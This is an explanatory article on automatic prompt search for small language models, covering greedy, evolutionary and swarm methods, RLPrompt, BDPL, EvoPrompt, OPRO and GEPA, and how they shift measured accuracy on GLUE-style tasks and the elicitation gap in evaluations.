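# How prompt search changes the measured accuracy of small language models

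## What does an accuracy score measure, and where does the prompt come in?

Prompt search is the automatic selection of words to place in front of a language model's input so that the model does better on a task. The search leaves the model unchanged. It tries many variants of the added text and keeps the one that scores best on a small set of examples with known answers. Researchers developed many of the methods on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, using language models that count as small today. The winning prompts are often strings that no person would write, yet they can raise a model's accuracy by several percentage points and occasionally by more than fifteen. These gains are useful to someone who needs a better classifier, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know how capable a model is, because testers commonly write one prompt,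 run the test and report the score.

### From word probabilities to a class

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use the model to classify an example, an experimenter writes a template, which is fixed text with a slot for the example, and picks a label word for each class. The experimenter then fills in the template, compares only the label words' probabilities, and takes the most probable label word as the model's answer.

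Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts*, compared several search methods head to head on small models of that time, and their set-up makes a good worked example. For SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they used this template:

`{prompt}. Sentence: {sentence}, Sentiment:`

The label words are "negative" and "positive". The slot marked "prompt" can stay empty or hold extra tokens.

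Take an invented review, "the plot creaks but the cast is a joy", which most people would call positive. With the prompt slot empty, the model reads:

`Sentence: the plot creaks but the cast is a joy, Sentiment:`

Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.27 to "negative" and 0.23 to "positive", and spreads the remaining half over words that play no part here. (These probabilities, and the ones below, are illustrative.) Rescaled so that the two label words add up to 1, they become 0.54 and 0.46. The answer is "negative", which is wrong. Now fill the slot with the five tokens that Zhou and colleagues' search found for this task:

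`cruise perfect properly review cruise. Sentence: the plot creaks but the cast is a joy, Sentiment:`

The review is the same, but the model's probabilities depend on all the text in its input, so they change. Suppose they are now 0.29 for "negative" and 0.71 for "positive". The model's answer changes to "positive", which is correct.

A prompt that corrects the model's answer on one review may cause errors on others, because the same five tokens go in front of every review. A string that contains "perfect", for example, might lead the model to label some negative reviews "positive". Accuracy is the share of test examples the model answers correctly, so it shows only the net effect of these changes. With the prompt slot empty, Flan-T5 base, the smaller of the two models compared, answered 744 of the 872 SST-2 test sentences correctly (85.32%). With the best prompt found by search, it answered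 788 correctly (90.37%). The prompt could have gained those 44 answers by correcting 44 errors and causing none, or by correcting 100 and causing 56 new ones.

### What the search maximises

A discrete prompt is a sequence of tokens added to the input, like the five above. It is called discrete to distinguish it from a "soft" prompt, a list of numbers that an optimiser tunes and feeds into the model in place of words, which requires access to the inside of the model. Because a discrete prompt is ordinary text, anyone who can send text to a model and see the output probabilities can search for one.

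Zhou and colleagues write the aim of the search as a formula:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[ R\big(f(C(p,x)),\, y\big) \right]$$

In this formula, *C(p, x)* is the template filled in with prompt *p* and example *x*. The model *f* turns that text into probabilities for the label words. The reward *R* compares those probabilities with the correct class *y* and gives a higher number for a better match. 𝔼 is the average reward over *D*, which is all the examples the task could produce. *P* is the set of prompts allowed in the search, and the best prompt, *p\**, is the one with the highest average reward.

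Nobody has all the examples that a task could produce, so in practice the search uses the average over *n* labelled ones:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R\big(f(C(p,x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The reward is usually a measure other than accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used negative cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label word. In the invented example, it rises from ln 0.46 ≈ −0.78 to ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, where zero would be perfect. With 32 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of about three points, so many prompts will tie, whereas the logarithm changes with every small shift in probability. But the prompt with the highest reward need not have the highest accuracy, because raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.71 to 0.85 increases the reward without changing the answer.

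The set *P* is also too large to search exhaustively. If each of five positions can hold any of 20,000 tokens, there are 3.2 × 10²¹ possible prompts. Scoring one candidate on the small labelled set, called a query, takes computing time, and the searches in this comparison used between 600 and 24,000 queries. Greedy, evolutionary and swarm methods differ in how they choose which prompts to try.

### Which examples the search may see

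A prompt chosen because it did well on certain examples tends to score higher on those examples than on others. Experimenters therefore divide the data into three sets. In prompt search, they use the training set to find tokens worth trying, the validation set to choose among prompts, and the test set only to measure the chosen prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ranks tuning a prompt on the data used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation.

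Zhou and colleagues used 16 examples per class for training and another 16 per class for validation, so a two-class task had 32 examples in each set. They deliberately kept the sets small, since much of the appeal of prompt search is that it needs little labelled data, but this makes the validation score imprecise. If a prompt's true accuracy is 85%, its score has a standard error of about six points on 32 examples, compared with 1.2 points on the 872 test sentences of SST-2.

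Six of the eight tasks below come from GLUE, a collection of language tests whose official test labels are not available to researchers. Zhou and colleagues therefore followed the usual practice of using GLUE's official validation set as their test set and taking their validation examples from GLUE's training data.

### The tasks and the models

Each of the eight tasks has two, three or four classes to choose from. The last column shows the searched prompts that Zhou and colleagues list for each task.

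| Task | What the model has to decide | Label words | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | negative, positive | cruise perfect properly review cruise |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | yes, no | answer respectively minimum tell answer |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open | yes, maybe, no | möchten kannst procent dass that |
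| MNLI | The same three-way question as in SNLI, on texts from many genres | yes, maybe, no | tell relevant statement suggest suggest |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | yes, no | leider respectively read grey respectively |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | no, yes | courses beschrieben serial vertical Über |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing | no, yes | suggest outside cause exists statement |
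| AG News | Which of four subject areas a news article belongs to | World, Sports, Business, Technology | prize computing panel Congress certified |

Blind guessing would get about half the answers right on a task with two classes, a third on SNLI and MNLI, and a quarter on AG News. A score of 49% is therefore well above guessing on SNLI but about the same as guessing on RTE, which has two classes.

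The two models in the 2023 comparison are Flan-T5 base, with about 250 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Flan-T5 large, with about 780 million. Google released both in 2022 after training them to follow written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, from 2019, have roughly 770 million and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only to continue text. "7B models" have around seven billion parameters, a common size for openly available models since 2023.

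### One model, many scores

An accuracy score measures a model and a prompt together, so the same model can get different scores with different prompts. Zhou and colleagues measured this variation for Flan-T5 base on RTE by testing 100 random five-token prompts. They did this four times, drawing the tokens from a different source each time: the whole vocabulary, a random tenth of it, a list of phrases frequent in the task's own texts, and a pool of tokens that had each raised the reward when tested alone. Scores were clearly higher overall with the last pool. Even a model's accuracy under a "typical prompt" is therefore not well defined unless we specify where the prompts come from.

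A fixed prompt, chosen in advance and used for every model, gives a single point in that spread. An empty slot is also a choice of prompt, so the 85.32% that Flan-T5 base scores on SST-2 with no added tokens is a single point too. Prompt search looks for a prompt whose score is near the top of the spread.

The template affects the score in the same way, and a difference in templates can go unnoticed when models are compared. On SNLI, with no searched tokens, Flan-T5 base scored 48.97% and Flan-T5 large scored 76.50%. Zhou and colleagues gave the base model a bare template, with the two sentences followed by "Entailment:", and gave the large model a longer one that explains the task and what each label word means, because the larger model makes better use of instructions. The 27.5-point difference therefore combines the effects of the model and the template, which can't be separated using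 these two scores alone.

Recent writing on evaluation makes the same point about much stronger models. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) write that a score under one static prompt measures one way of invoking the model and does not fully characterise what the model can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about capability is only a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited that capability.

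Elicitation is the effort to get a trained model to show what it can do, and prompt search is a narrow form of it. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also includes giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given prompt and the best score that stronger elicitation has obtained. Aali and colleagues measured it on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions. The small open model Qwen3 4B scored 44.9% under the standard prompt of a public leaderboard and 68.6% under the best alternative they tried, a gap of 23.7 points. For OpenAI's o3 Mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, the gap on the same questions was 1.3 points. Qwen3 4B reached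 its best score with methods that add solved examples to the prompt. The best prompt for o3 Mini kept the leaderboard's instruction, added no examples, and changed only the format around it. Because a better prompt may still be found, a measured gap is closer to a lower bound than to a final figure.

METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made an early attempt to measure the gap for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate on 195 tasks from 5% to 30%. METR's work on prompts, tools and extra computation then raised it to 38%, but this second gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to get from a model that its developer has already trained well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

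Evaluators care about the gap because they can mistake a low score under a poor prompt for a missing ability, and a decision to release a model may rest on that score. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

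## How do greedy, evolutionary and swarm search find a prompt?

Scoring all 3.2 × 10²¹ possible five-token prompts would take a single graphics card almost two trillion years. This assumes a rate of roughly 55 candidates a second, based on timings that Zhou and colleagues published for Flan-T5 base.

A practical search can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. It can shrink the token pool before it starts and use the scores so far to choose what to try next. ClaPS (Clustering and Pruning for Efficient Black-box Prompt Search), a method from Zhou and colleagues, does both by cutting the pool to 200 tokens and then running a greedy, evolutionary or swarm search on them.

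### Cutting the pool to 200 tokens

The cut begins with clustering, which needs no labelled examples. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with related uses tend to have vectors close together. Zhou and colleagues use only tokens that begin with a space, which rules out most word fragments and stray symbols. They then use the k-means++ algorithm to find 2,000 cluster centres and keep the token closest to each one. After they removed repeated words, 1,867 tokens remained.

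A searcher who can only send text to a closed model cannot read its token vectors, so they would have to use vectors from an open model or skip the clustering. Skipping it is slow, because the next step then has to score the whole vocabulary.

That next step is pruning. The program puts each token *v* in the prompt slot by itself and measures how much the reward changes compared with an empty slot:

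$$\Delta R(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[R\big(f(C(v,x_i)),\,y_i\big) - R\big(f(C(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

*C(x)* is the template with nothing in the slot, *C(v, x)* is the template with the token *v* added, and *N* is the number of labelled training examples, which Zhou and colleagues set to 16. The reward is again the logarithm of the probability of the correct label word.

In an invented case with two examples, the model gives the right label words probabilities of 0.46 and 0.80 when the slot is empty. Putting the token "review" in front changes these to 0.60 and 0.74. The reward rises by 0.27 on the first example and falls by 0.08 on the second, so the average change, Δ*R*, is about +0.09.

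Zhou and colleagues computed Δ*R* for every token in the vocabulary on RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. About 1% of tokens had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions. The great majority made almost no difference or lowered the reward. ClaPS therefore keeps only the 200 tokens with the highest Δ*R*, which leaves 200⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹¹ possible prompts, ten billion times fewer than before. Scoring them all at 55 a second would still take more than 180 years, so the choice of search algorithm matters.

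Both steps can discard useful tokens. Clustering may drop an influential token because a less influential one lies nearer the cluster's centre. Pruning evaluates each token in isolation, so it removes tokens that do nothing alone but work well beside another, and no later algorithm can recover them. Zhou and colleagues found that combining the most influential tokens does not necessarily give the best prompt, so a pool of 200 is a compromise, small enough to search but large enough to include tokens below the very top of the ranking.

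### Greedy search

Greedy search builds the prompt from left to right. It scores each of the 200 tokens as a one-token prompt and keeps the best. It then adds each of the 200 tokens in turn after the first, scores the resulting two-token prompts and again keeps the best. If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the tokens chosen so far and *V* is the pruned pool, the next token is

$$p_{k+1} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} R\big(f(C(p_1 \ldots p_k\, v,\; x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

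The search stops after five tokens. A token can appear more than once, as "cruise" does in the prompt for film reviews. The initial pruning takes about 2,000 queries, and the five rounds of 200 candidates take another 1,000, for a total of about 3,000. The algorithm is deterministic, so the same pool and labelled examples always produce the same prompt.

The drawback of this saving is that greedy search never revises a choice. Suppose the pool has only three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt has two positions. The scores below are invented.

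| Prompt | Score | What greedy search does |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.70 | Tries it and keeps it as the first token |
| *b* | 0.65 | Tries it and drops it |
| *c* | 0.60 | Tries it and drops it |
| *a b*, the best pair containing *a* | 0.72 | Tries it and returns it as the answer |
| *b c* | 0.80 | Never tries it |

Once greedy search has chosen *a* as the first token, the highest score it can reach is 0.72. It never scores the better prompt, which starts with a token that came second in the first round. This could happen if *a* and *b* correct mostly the same errors, so combining them gains little, while *b* and *c* correct different ones.

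Greedy search is risky because a token's effect on the score depends on the tokens around it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, give an example with whole phrases. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 71.8% correctly with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." With an instruction that merged the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", it answered only 49.4% correctly.

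A common remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial prompts at each step instead of one. In the toy case, a beam of two would keep both *a* and *b* after the first round, then score *b c* and find the prompt worth 0.80. It would still miss that prompt if *b* had ranked third. With 200 tokens and five positions, a beam of two needs 1,800 queries, compared with 1,000 for greedy search.

Only experiments can show how often greedy search falls into such a trap. On Flan-T5 base, greedy search had the best average of the three algorithms that Zhou and colleagues tried. Either deep traps were rare on these tasks, or the other algorithms also missed the better prompts.

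### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works with complete prompts from the start and changes many of them at once. The version in ClaPS runs like this:

1. Draw 128 five-token prompts at random from the pruned pool. This set is the population.
2. Score every prompt on the validation set and keep the best 10%, about a dozen, as seeds.
3. Make 64 new prompts by crossover: pick two seeds at random and exchange tokens between them.
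4. Make another 64 by mutation: take a seed and, with a fixed probability, swap a token for another from the pool.
5. Score the 128 new prompts and repeat. After 30 rounds, return the prompt with the best validation reward seen in any round.

Suppose two seeds are "review perfect tell mind exists" and "suggest ask properly cruise statement". Crossover could join the first two tokens of the first seed to the last three of the second, giving "review perfect properly cruise statement". Mutation might then replace "statement" with "answer".

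Crossover can get past the point where greedy search got stuck. If the population contains *b a* and *a c*, both can score close to 0.72 and survive as seeds. Taking the first token from one and the second from the other gives *b c*, which scores 0.80. The parents' scores don't have to come from *b* or *c*, as long as both tokens stay in the population long enough to be combined. That is likely when the pool is small but depends on luck when it is large.

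The size of the token pool affects how much of it an evolutionary search can try. The starting population has 128 × 5 = 640 token positions. With a pool of 200, each token appears about three times on average, so nearly all of them appear in at least one prompt. With a vocabulary of 20,000, at most 640 tokens (about 3%) can appear in the starting population. If each mutation brings in one new token, the remaining 29 rounds add fewer than 1,900 more, so the search never tries most of the vocabulary.

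Thirty rounds of 128 prompts make 3,840 queries. Pruning adds about 2,000, for a total of about 5,840, which Zhou and colleagues round to 6,000. Unlike greedy search, this algorithm depends on chance at every stage, so its result varies with the seed, the random starting point of the run.

### Particle swarm search

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, with flocks of birds as the model. Each candidate solution is a "particle" that moves through the space of solutions. It is pulled towards the best place it has been and towards the best place any particle has been. When the solutions are lists of numbers, the rule for each number in the list is

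$$v \leftarrow \omega v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

The particle's position is *x* and its velocity is *v*. Its best position so far is *p*, and the group's best is *g*. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity carries over, *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the strength of the pulls toward *p* and *g*, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers that keep the paths from being identical.

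This rule fails for words, because "review" minus "answer" has no meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts the rule to words, originally to replace words in a text so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. ClaPS uses this version, which redefines the terms as follows.

| Term | When positions are numbers | When positions are words |
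|---|---|---|
| Position | A point in space | A sequence of words |
| Velocity | The size and direction of the next step | A number for each place in the sequence, which sets the chance of replacing the word there |
| Own best | The highest-scoring point this particle has visited | The highest-scoring sequence this particle has held |
| Group best | The highest-scoring point any particle has visited | The highest-scoring sequence any particle has held |

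Subtraction gives way to a test of whether two words match. For each place in the sequence, the new velocity is

$$v \leftarrow \omega v + (1-\omega)\big[I(p,x) + I(g,x)\big]$$

where *I* is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵛ), turns the velocity into a probability between 0 and 1.

The particle then moves in two stages. In the first, it moves towards its own best with a certain probability, and if it does, it copies each word from there with a probability set by the velocity. In the second, it may move towards the group best in the same way, whether or not it moved in the first. Suppose a particle holds "tell mind review answer exists", its own best is "tell perfect review answer exists", and the group best is "cruise perfect review suggest exists". The first stage might copy "perfect", and the second might copy "cruise" but not "suggest".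 The particle would then hold "cruise perfect review answer exists", which differs from both bests and may score higher than either.

Read literally, the published rule gives a word that already matches both bests a higher velocity, and so a higher chance of replacement, than a word that matches neither. This is odd, because only the second word can gain from copying. With ω at 0.8 and an old velocity of 0.5, the chances are 69% and 50%. The swarm still moves towards the best positions, because copying can only bring it closer, but it would move faster if the signs were reversed. Zhou and colleagues adapted Zang and colleagues' published program, so their results depend on the rule in that program, whose signs may differ from those in the published rule.

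Zang and colleagues also change the balance over time. Early on, a particle moves towards its own best with a probability of 0.8 and towards the group best with a probability of 0.2. By the last round, these probabilities are reversed and the inertia weight has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. The particles therefore spread out first and gather later. After each move, a mutation step like the one in evolutionary search replaces words at random, which keeps bringing in sequences that no particle has held.

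An attack on a classifier has to keep the text close to the original, and it can stop at the first wrong answer. A prompt search has no original text to stay close to, and more searching may always find a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed restrictions such as the one that allowed only substitutions, and ran the swarm for a full 40 rounds. They don't list a query count for the swarm search, but with the 60 particles that Zang and colleagues used, 40 rounds would take about 2,400 queries, or 4,400 with pruning.

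In *Code for Survival of the Most Influential Prompts*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) let the user choose the algorithm, so greedy, evolutionary and swarm search can all run on the same pool. They warn that all three are sensitive to the hand-written template. A ranking under one template may therefore not hold under another.

### Learning which tokens to use

Greedy, evolutionary and swarm search all operate directly on prompts. Another approach is to adjust the probabilities used to draw prompts. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both approaches as ways of solving the same maximisation problem. It divides the field into methods that use a language model to propose prompts, evolutionary methods, gradient-based methods and reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared ClaPS with two methods that learn probabilities, RLPrompt and BDPL.

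*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a small language model, called the policy, to write prompts for the model that does the task. The policy is a compact model such as distilGPT-2, with its original parameters frozen and a small trainable component added. It writes a prompt of two or five tokens, one at a time, choosing from the whole vocabulary. The task model then classifies labelled examples with that prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the added component to make tokens that led to high rewards more likely. The reward is based on the gap between the probability of the right label word and the highest probability among the other label words, and the gap is multiplied by a large number when the answer is correct. Deng and colleagues chose this form because a reward based only on the right label's probability can favour prompts that push the model towards one class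 whatever the input. Because some examples are easier than others, they also compare each prompt's reward on an example with the rewards of other prompts on the same example. After training, the policy writes its most probable prompt, and the added component is no longer needed.

BDPL, from Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, does without a second language model. It keeps a table with a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each token in the pool, and each entry is the probability of putting that token in that position. In every round it draws *I* prompts from the table, measures the loss *L* of each (the negative of a reward, so lower is better), and estimates which way to shift the probabilities:

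$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L(T^{(k)}) - \bar{L}\big)\,\nabla \log P\big(t_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here *T*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th prompt drawn, *t*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its token in position *i*, and *L̄* is the average loss of the round. Each update moves the table a small step against *g*, so tokens from prompts with a below-average loss become more probable. Subtracting *L̄* reduces noise in the estimate. The final adjustment keeps each row a valid set of probabilities that add up to 1.

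The table treats the positions as independent. It can record that *b* does well in first place, but not that *b* does well there only if *c* follows. Greedy search failed on combinations of this kind. BDPL's pool is also small, between 50 and 200 words and phrases, because Diao and colleagues found that a larger one made the process unstable. They fill it with word groups that often occur together in the task's training sentences, although a phrase can be common in film reviews without helping the model judge them. ClaPS ends up with a pool of similar size but chooses the tokens by their measured effect on the model.

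### Counting the cost

Zhou and colleagues compared how much computation these procedures use on SST-2, the film review task, with Flan-T5 base. The table lists each total with the settings that produce it.

| Search procedure | Queries for pruning | Queries for the search itself | Reported total | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 200-token pool | about 2,000 | 5 × 200 = 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.86 |
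| Evolutionary, 200-token pool | about 2,000 | 30 × 128 = 3,840 | 6,000 | 1.80 |
| Evolutionary, pruning without clustering | about 20,000 | 30 × 128 = 3,840 | 24,000 | 7.65 |
| Evolutionary, whole vocabulary | none | 30 × 128 = 3,840 | 4,000 | 1.26 |
| BDPL | none | 30 × 20 = 600 | 600 | 0.20 |
| RLPrompt | none | 12,000 training steps | 12,000 | 65.1 |

For greedy search, choosing the pool takes twice as many queries as searching it. Clustering cuts the number of queries needed for pruning from about 20,000 to 2,000. The three evolutionary rows all use 3,840 queries for the search itself, so differences in their accuracy reflect the pool more than the amount of searching.

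Query counts can mislead when methods do different amounts of work per query. RLPrompt used twice as many queries as evolutionary search with pruning but took 36 times as long. Each RLPrompt step also has to run and update the policy, and Deng and colleagues' design samples a batch of prompts for each input. BDPL's query total is low because its default settings are 20 prompts a round for 30 rounds. To check whether it needed more rounds, Zhou and colleagues also ran it for 360 rounds, or about 7,200 queries, and saw only a marginal improvement over an empty slot.

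### Searches in which a language model rewrites the instruction

Swapping tokens one at a time ignores grammar. Since 2023, much of the work on prompt search has used a capable language model to propose changes to whole instructions written in ordinary language.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, keep the evolutionary framework but use GPT-3.5 for crossover and mutation. The starting population mixes human-written and model-generated instructions. In the genetic version, the program picks two parents with probabilities proportional to their scores, and GPT-3.5 blends them into a new instruction and then alters it. The best *N* of the old and new instructions go on to the next round. This way of picking parents favors high scorers much less than the top-10% rule in ClaPS does. An instruction that scores 0.90 is only about 6% more likely to be picked than one that scores 0.85.

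A second version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, an algorithm that changes a numerical solution by adding a scaled difference between two others. For text, GPT-3.5 finds the parts in which two instructions differ, changes only those parts, and combines them with the best instruction so far. It then mixes the result with one member of the population, and the new instruction replaces that member if it scores higher. For example, "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" and "Say whether the comment is positive or negative" differ only in the verb and the noun, so GPT-3.5 changes those words and keeps the rest, on the theory that wording shared by good instructions is probably helping. *SwarmPrompt*, by Shriyan, Srinivasan and colleagues, similarly combines language models with particle swarm search and with grey wolf optimisation, another swarm algorithm.

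OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to write new instructions without explicit crossover or mutation. At each step, the program gives the model the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three examples of the task, and asks for a new instruction that will score higher. It does this eight times, scores the results and updates the list. The default is 200 steps, or 1,600 instructions. The list runs from the lowest score to the highest, which gave better results than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because text near the end of the input has more influence on what the model writes next. Good instructions can turn up early. In a run on school mathematics problems, "Let's do the math!" appeared at step 6 and scored 78.2% on the training examples, while the run's best instruction, found at step 107, scored 80.2%.

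OPRO's optimising model receives only a score for each past instruction. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe Genetic-Pareto (GEPA), a method that also gives the model evidence of why a prompt scored as it did. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records what happened: the model's reasoning, its use of tools, and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to its collection of prompts and scores it on a larger validation set. In a task that needs facts from several documents, the starting prompt was a single line requesting a search query. The final prompt ran to a page. It advised the model to look for documents that the first search had missed and warned against merely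 rephrasing the question.

GEPA also has a rule for choosing which prompt to revise next, which addresses the weakness shown in the toy case above. Suppose there are eight validation examples. Prompt X solves the first six, and prompt Y solves the first three and the last two. A search that always revises the leader would revise only X. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best or joint best on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on some. It therefore keeps Y, which solves two examples that X does not, but would drop a prompt that solved only the first three. It then picks X or Y at random, with odds of six to five, because X is best or joint best on six examples and Y on five.

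Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule against two simpler ones on four tasks, using the open model Qwen3 8B and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. From a starting average of 48.84, always revising the best-scoring prompt raised the score by 6.05 points, a beam of four prompts raised it by 5.11, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44. Always revising the best-scoring prompt lowered the score on one task, a test of following precise instructions, by more than six points. These searches revise whole instructions instead of adding tokens, so the result does not show how often greedy token search gets stuck. It does suggest that keeping more candidates is not enough, since the beam did slightly worse than revising only the best-scoring prompt.

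Agrawal and colleagues measure GEPA's budgets in rollouts, unlike the budgets in the table. A rollout is one run on one example, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 per task with Qwen3 8B. A query in ClaPS covers all 32 validation examples of a two-class task, so the evolutionary search's 3,840 queries amount to about 123,000 single runs. But a run in ClaPS only reads the probabilities of a few label words, whereas a GEPA rollout can involve several calls to the model and pages of reasoning.

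## How much does accuracy change with the search procedure?

On Flan-T5 base, searching a pruned pool raised average accuracy over the eight tasks from 66.60% to between 72.66% and 74.35%, depending on which of three algorithms was used. Greedy search had the highest average and used the fewest queries, but its lead came mostly from one task, and evolutionary search was more accurate on the larger model.

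The table gives the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues measured on Flan-T5 base. Most entries are averages over five seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds in parentheses. The exceptions are the template alone, which involves no randomness, and greedy search, which was run once.

| Task | Template alone | BDPL | RLPrompt | Evolutionary, whole vocabulary | Evolutionary, pruned pool | Greedy, pruned pool | Swarm, pruned pool |
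|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.32 | 84.89 (2.29) | 86.01 (1.32) | 85.85 (1.79) | 87.78 (1.77) | 90.37 | 87.55 (1.81) |
| RTE | 73.65 | 72.27 (2.37) | 78.52 (0.60) | 77.47 (1.13) | 81.23 (0.56) | 79.42 | 79.93 (1.85) |
| SNLI | 48.97 | 51.65 (3.95) | 63.06 (0.42) | 59.30 (2.27) | 65.92 (3.14) | 63.47 | 66.12 (3.35) |
| QNLI | 62.40 | 61.53 (1.81) | 74.85 (3.40) | 65.83 (2.20) | 70.52 (2.04) | 80.07 | 69.45 (1.73) |
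| MNLI | 43.15 | 42.52 (4.29) | 57.60 (0.88) | 47.30 (3.85) | 50.45 (3.09) | 57.02 | 53.71 (1.78) |
| MRPC | 69.12 | 71.49 (7.93) | 58.82 (1.83) | 72.74 (1.11) | 68.43 (3.03) | 65.93 | 70.83 (2.14) |
| QQP | 79.07 | 68.44 (2.64) | 80.09 (0.59) | 80.57 (1.76) | 80.87 (0.75) | 81.40 | 81.51 (0.25) |
| AG News | 71.15 | 70.71 (0.60) | 76.91 (0.76) | 77.20 (1.76) | 76.06 (0.86) | 77.13 | 77.03 (1.13) |
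| Average | 66.60 | 65.44 | 71.98 | 70.78 | 72.66 | 74.35 | 73.27 |

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters on a small labelled set of the same size. Fine-tuning averaged 65.16% accuracy, slightly worse than the unmodified model with the bare template. It scored 51.55% on RTE, about the same as guessing, and beat every prompt search only on AG News, with 83.62%.

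### Searching, pruning and the choice of algorithm

The total gain over the template is 6 to 8 points, but it includes the effect of pruning. Evolutionary search had the same budget on the whole vocabulary as on the pruned pool, so the whole-vocabulary column can be used to separate the effect of searching from that of pruning. Comparing the template with evolutionary search on the whole vocabulary shows the effect of searching, and comparing evolutionary search on the two pools shows the effect of pruning. The effect of the algorithm is the difference between evolutionary and greedy search on the pruned pool.

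| Change | Average effect, Flan-T5 base | Standard error over tasks | Tasks improved | Average effect, Flan-T5 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search of the whole vocabulary instead of the template alone | +4.2 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 | +2.3 |
| Pruning the pool | +1.9 | 1.2 | 6 of 8 | +1.2 |
| Greedy instead of evolutionary search | +1.7 | 1.6 | 5 of 8 | −0.9 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the eight task-level effects divided by √8. It roughly indicates how far the average might move with eight other similar tasks. Only the effect of searching is large compared with its standard error, at about four times its size. The effect of pruning is one and a half times its standard error, and the advantage of greedy search is barely larger than its standard error.

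Pruning raised accuracy most on SNLI, by 6.6 points, but lowered it by 4.3 points on MRPC and 1.1 on AG News. A pool of 200 tokens may sometimes leave out tokens that a task needs, which would explain the drops, though the MRPC figure is also one of the noisiest in the table.

Prompt search does not always improve accuracy. BDPL scored 1.2 points below the template on average and 10.6 points below it on QQP. RLPrompt gained 5.4 points on average but lost 10.3 on MRPC. It beat evolutionary search on the whole vocabulary, 71.98 to 70.78, but took about fifty times as long on SST-2. Pruning the pool gave a similar improvement in less time. Average accuracy was 8.9 points higher with greedy search on the pruned pool than with BDPL, a gap about five times the range among the three algorithms that share a pool.

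Smaller settings matter too. With evolutionary search, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of tokens in the prompt and the number of clusters used to build the pool:

| Setting | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 5 tokens, 2,000 clusters | 87.78 | 81.23 |
| 2 tokens | 87.04 | 80.07 |
| 10 tokens | 87.41 | 79.49 |
| 1,000 clusters | 88.19 | 77.91 |
| 6,000 clusters | 87.66 | 80.43 |
| 20,000 clusters | 87.84 | 81.95 |

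Halving the number of clusters lowered accuracy on RTE by 3.3 points, while the largest difference between the three algorithms on that task was 1.8 points. On SST-2, the same change raised accuracy slightly. Ten-token prompts did no better than five-token prompts, even though a longer prompt could in principle do more. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of searching a higher-dimensional space.

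### One task decides the ranking

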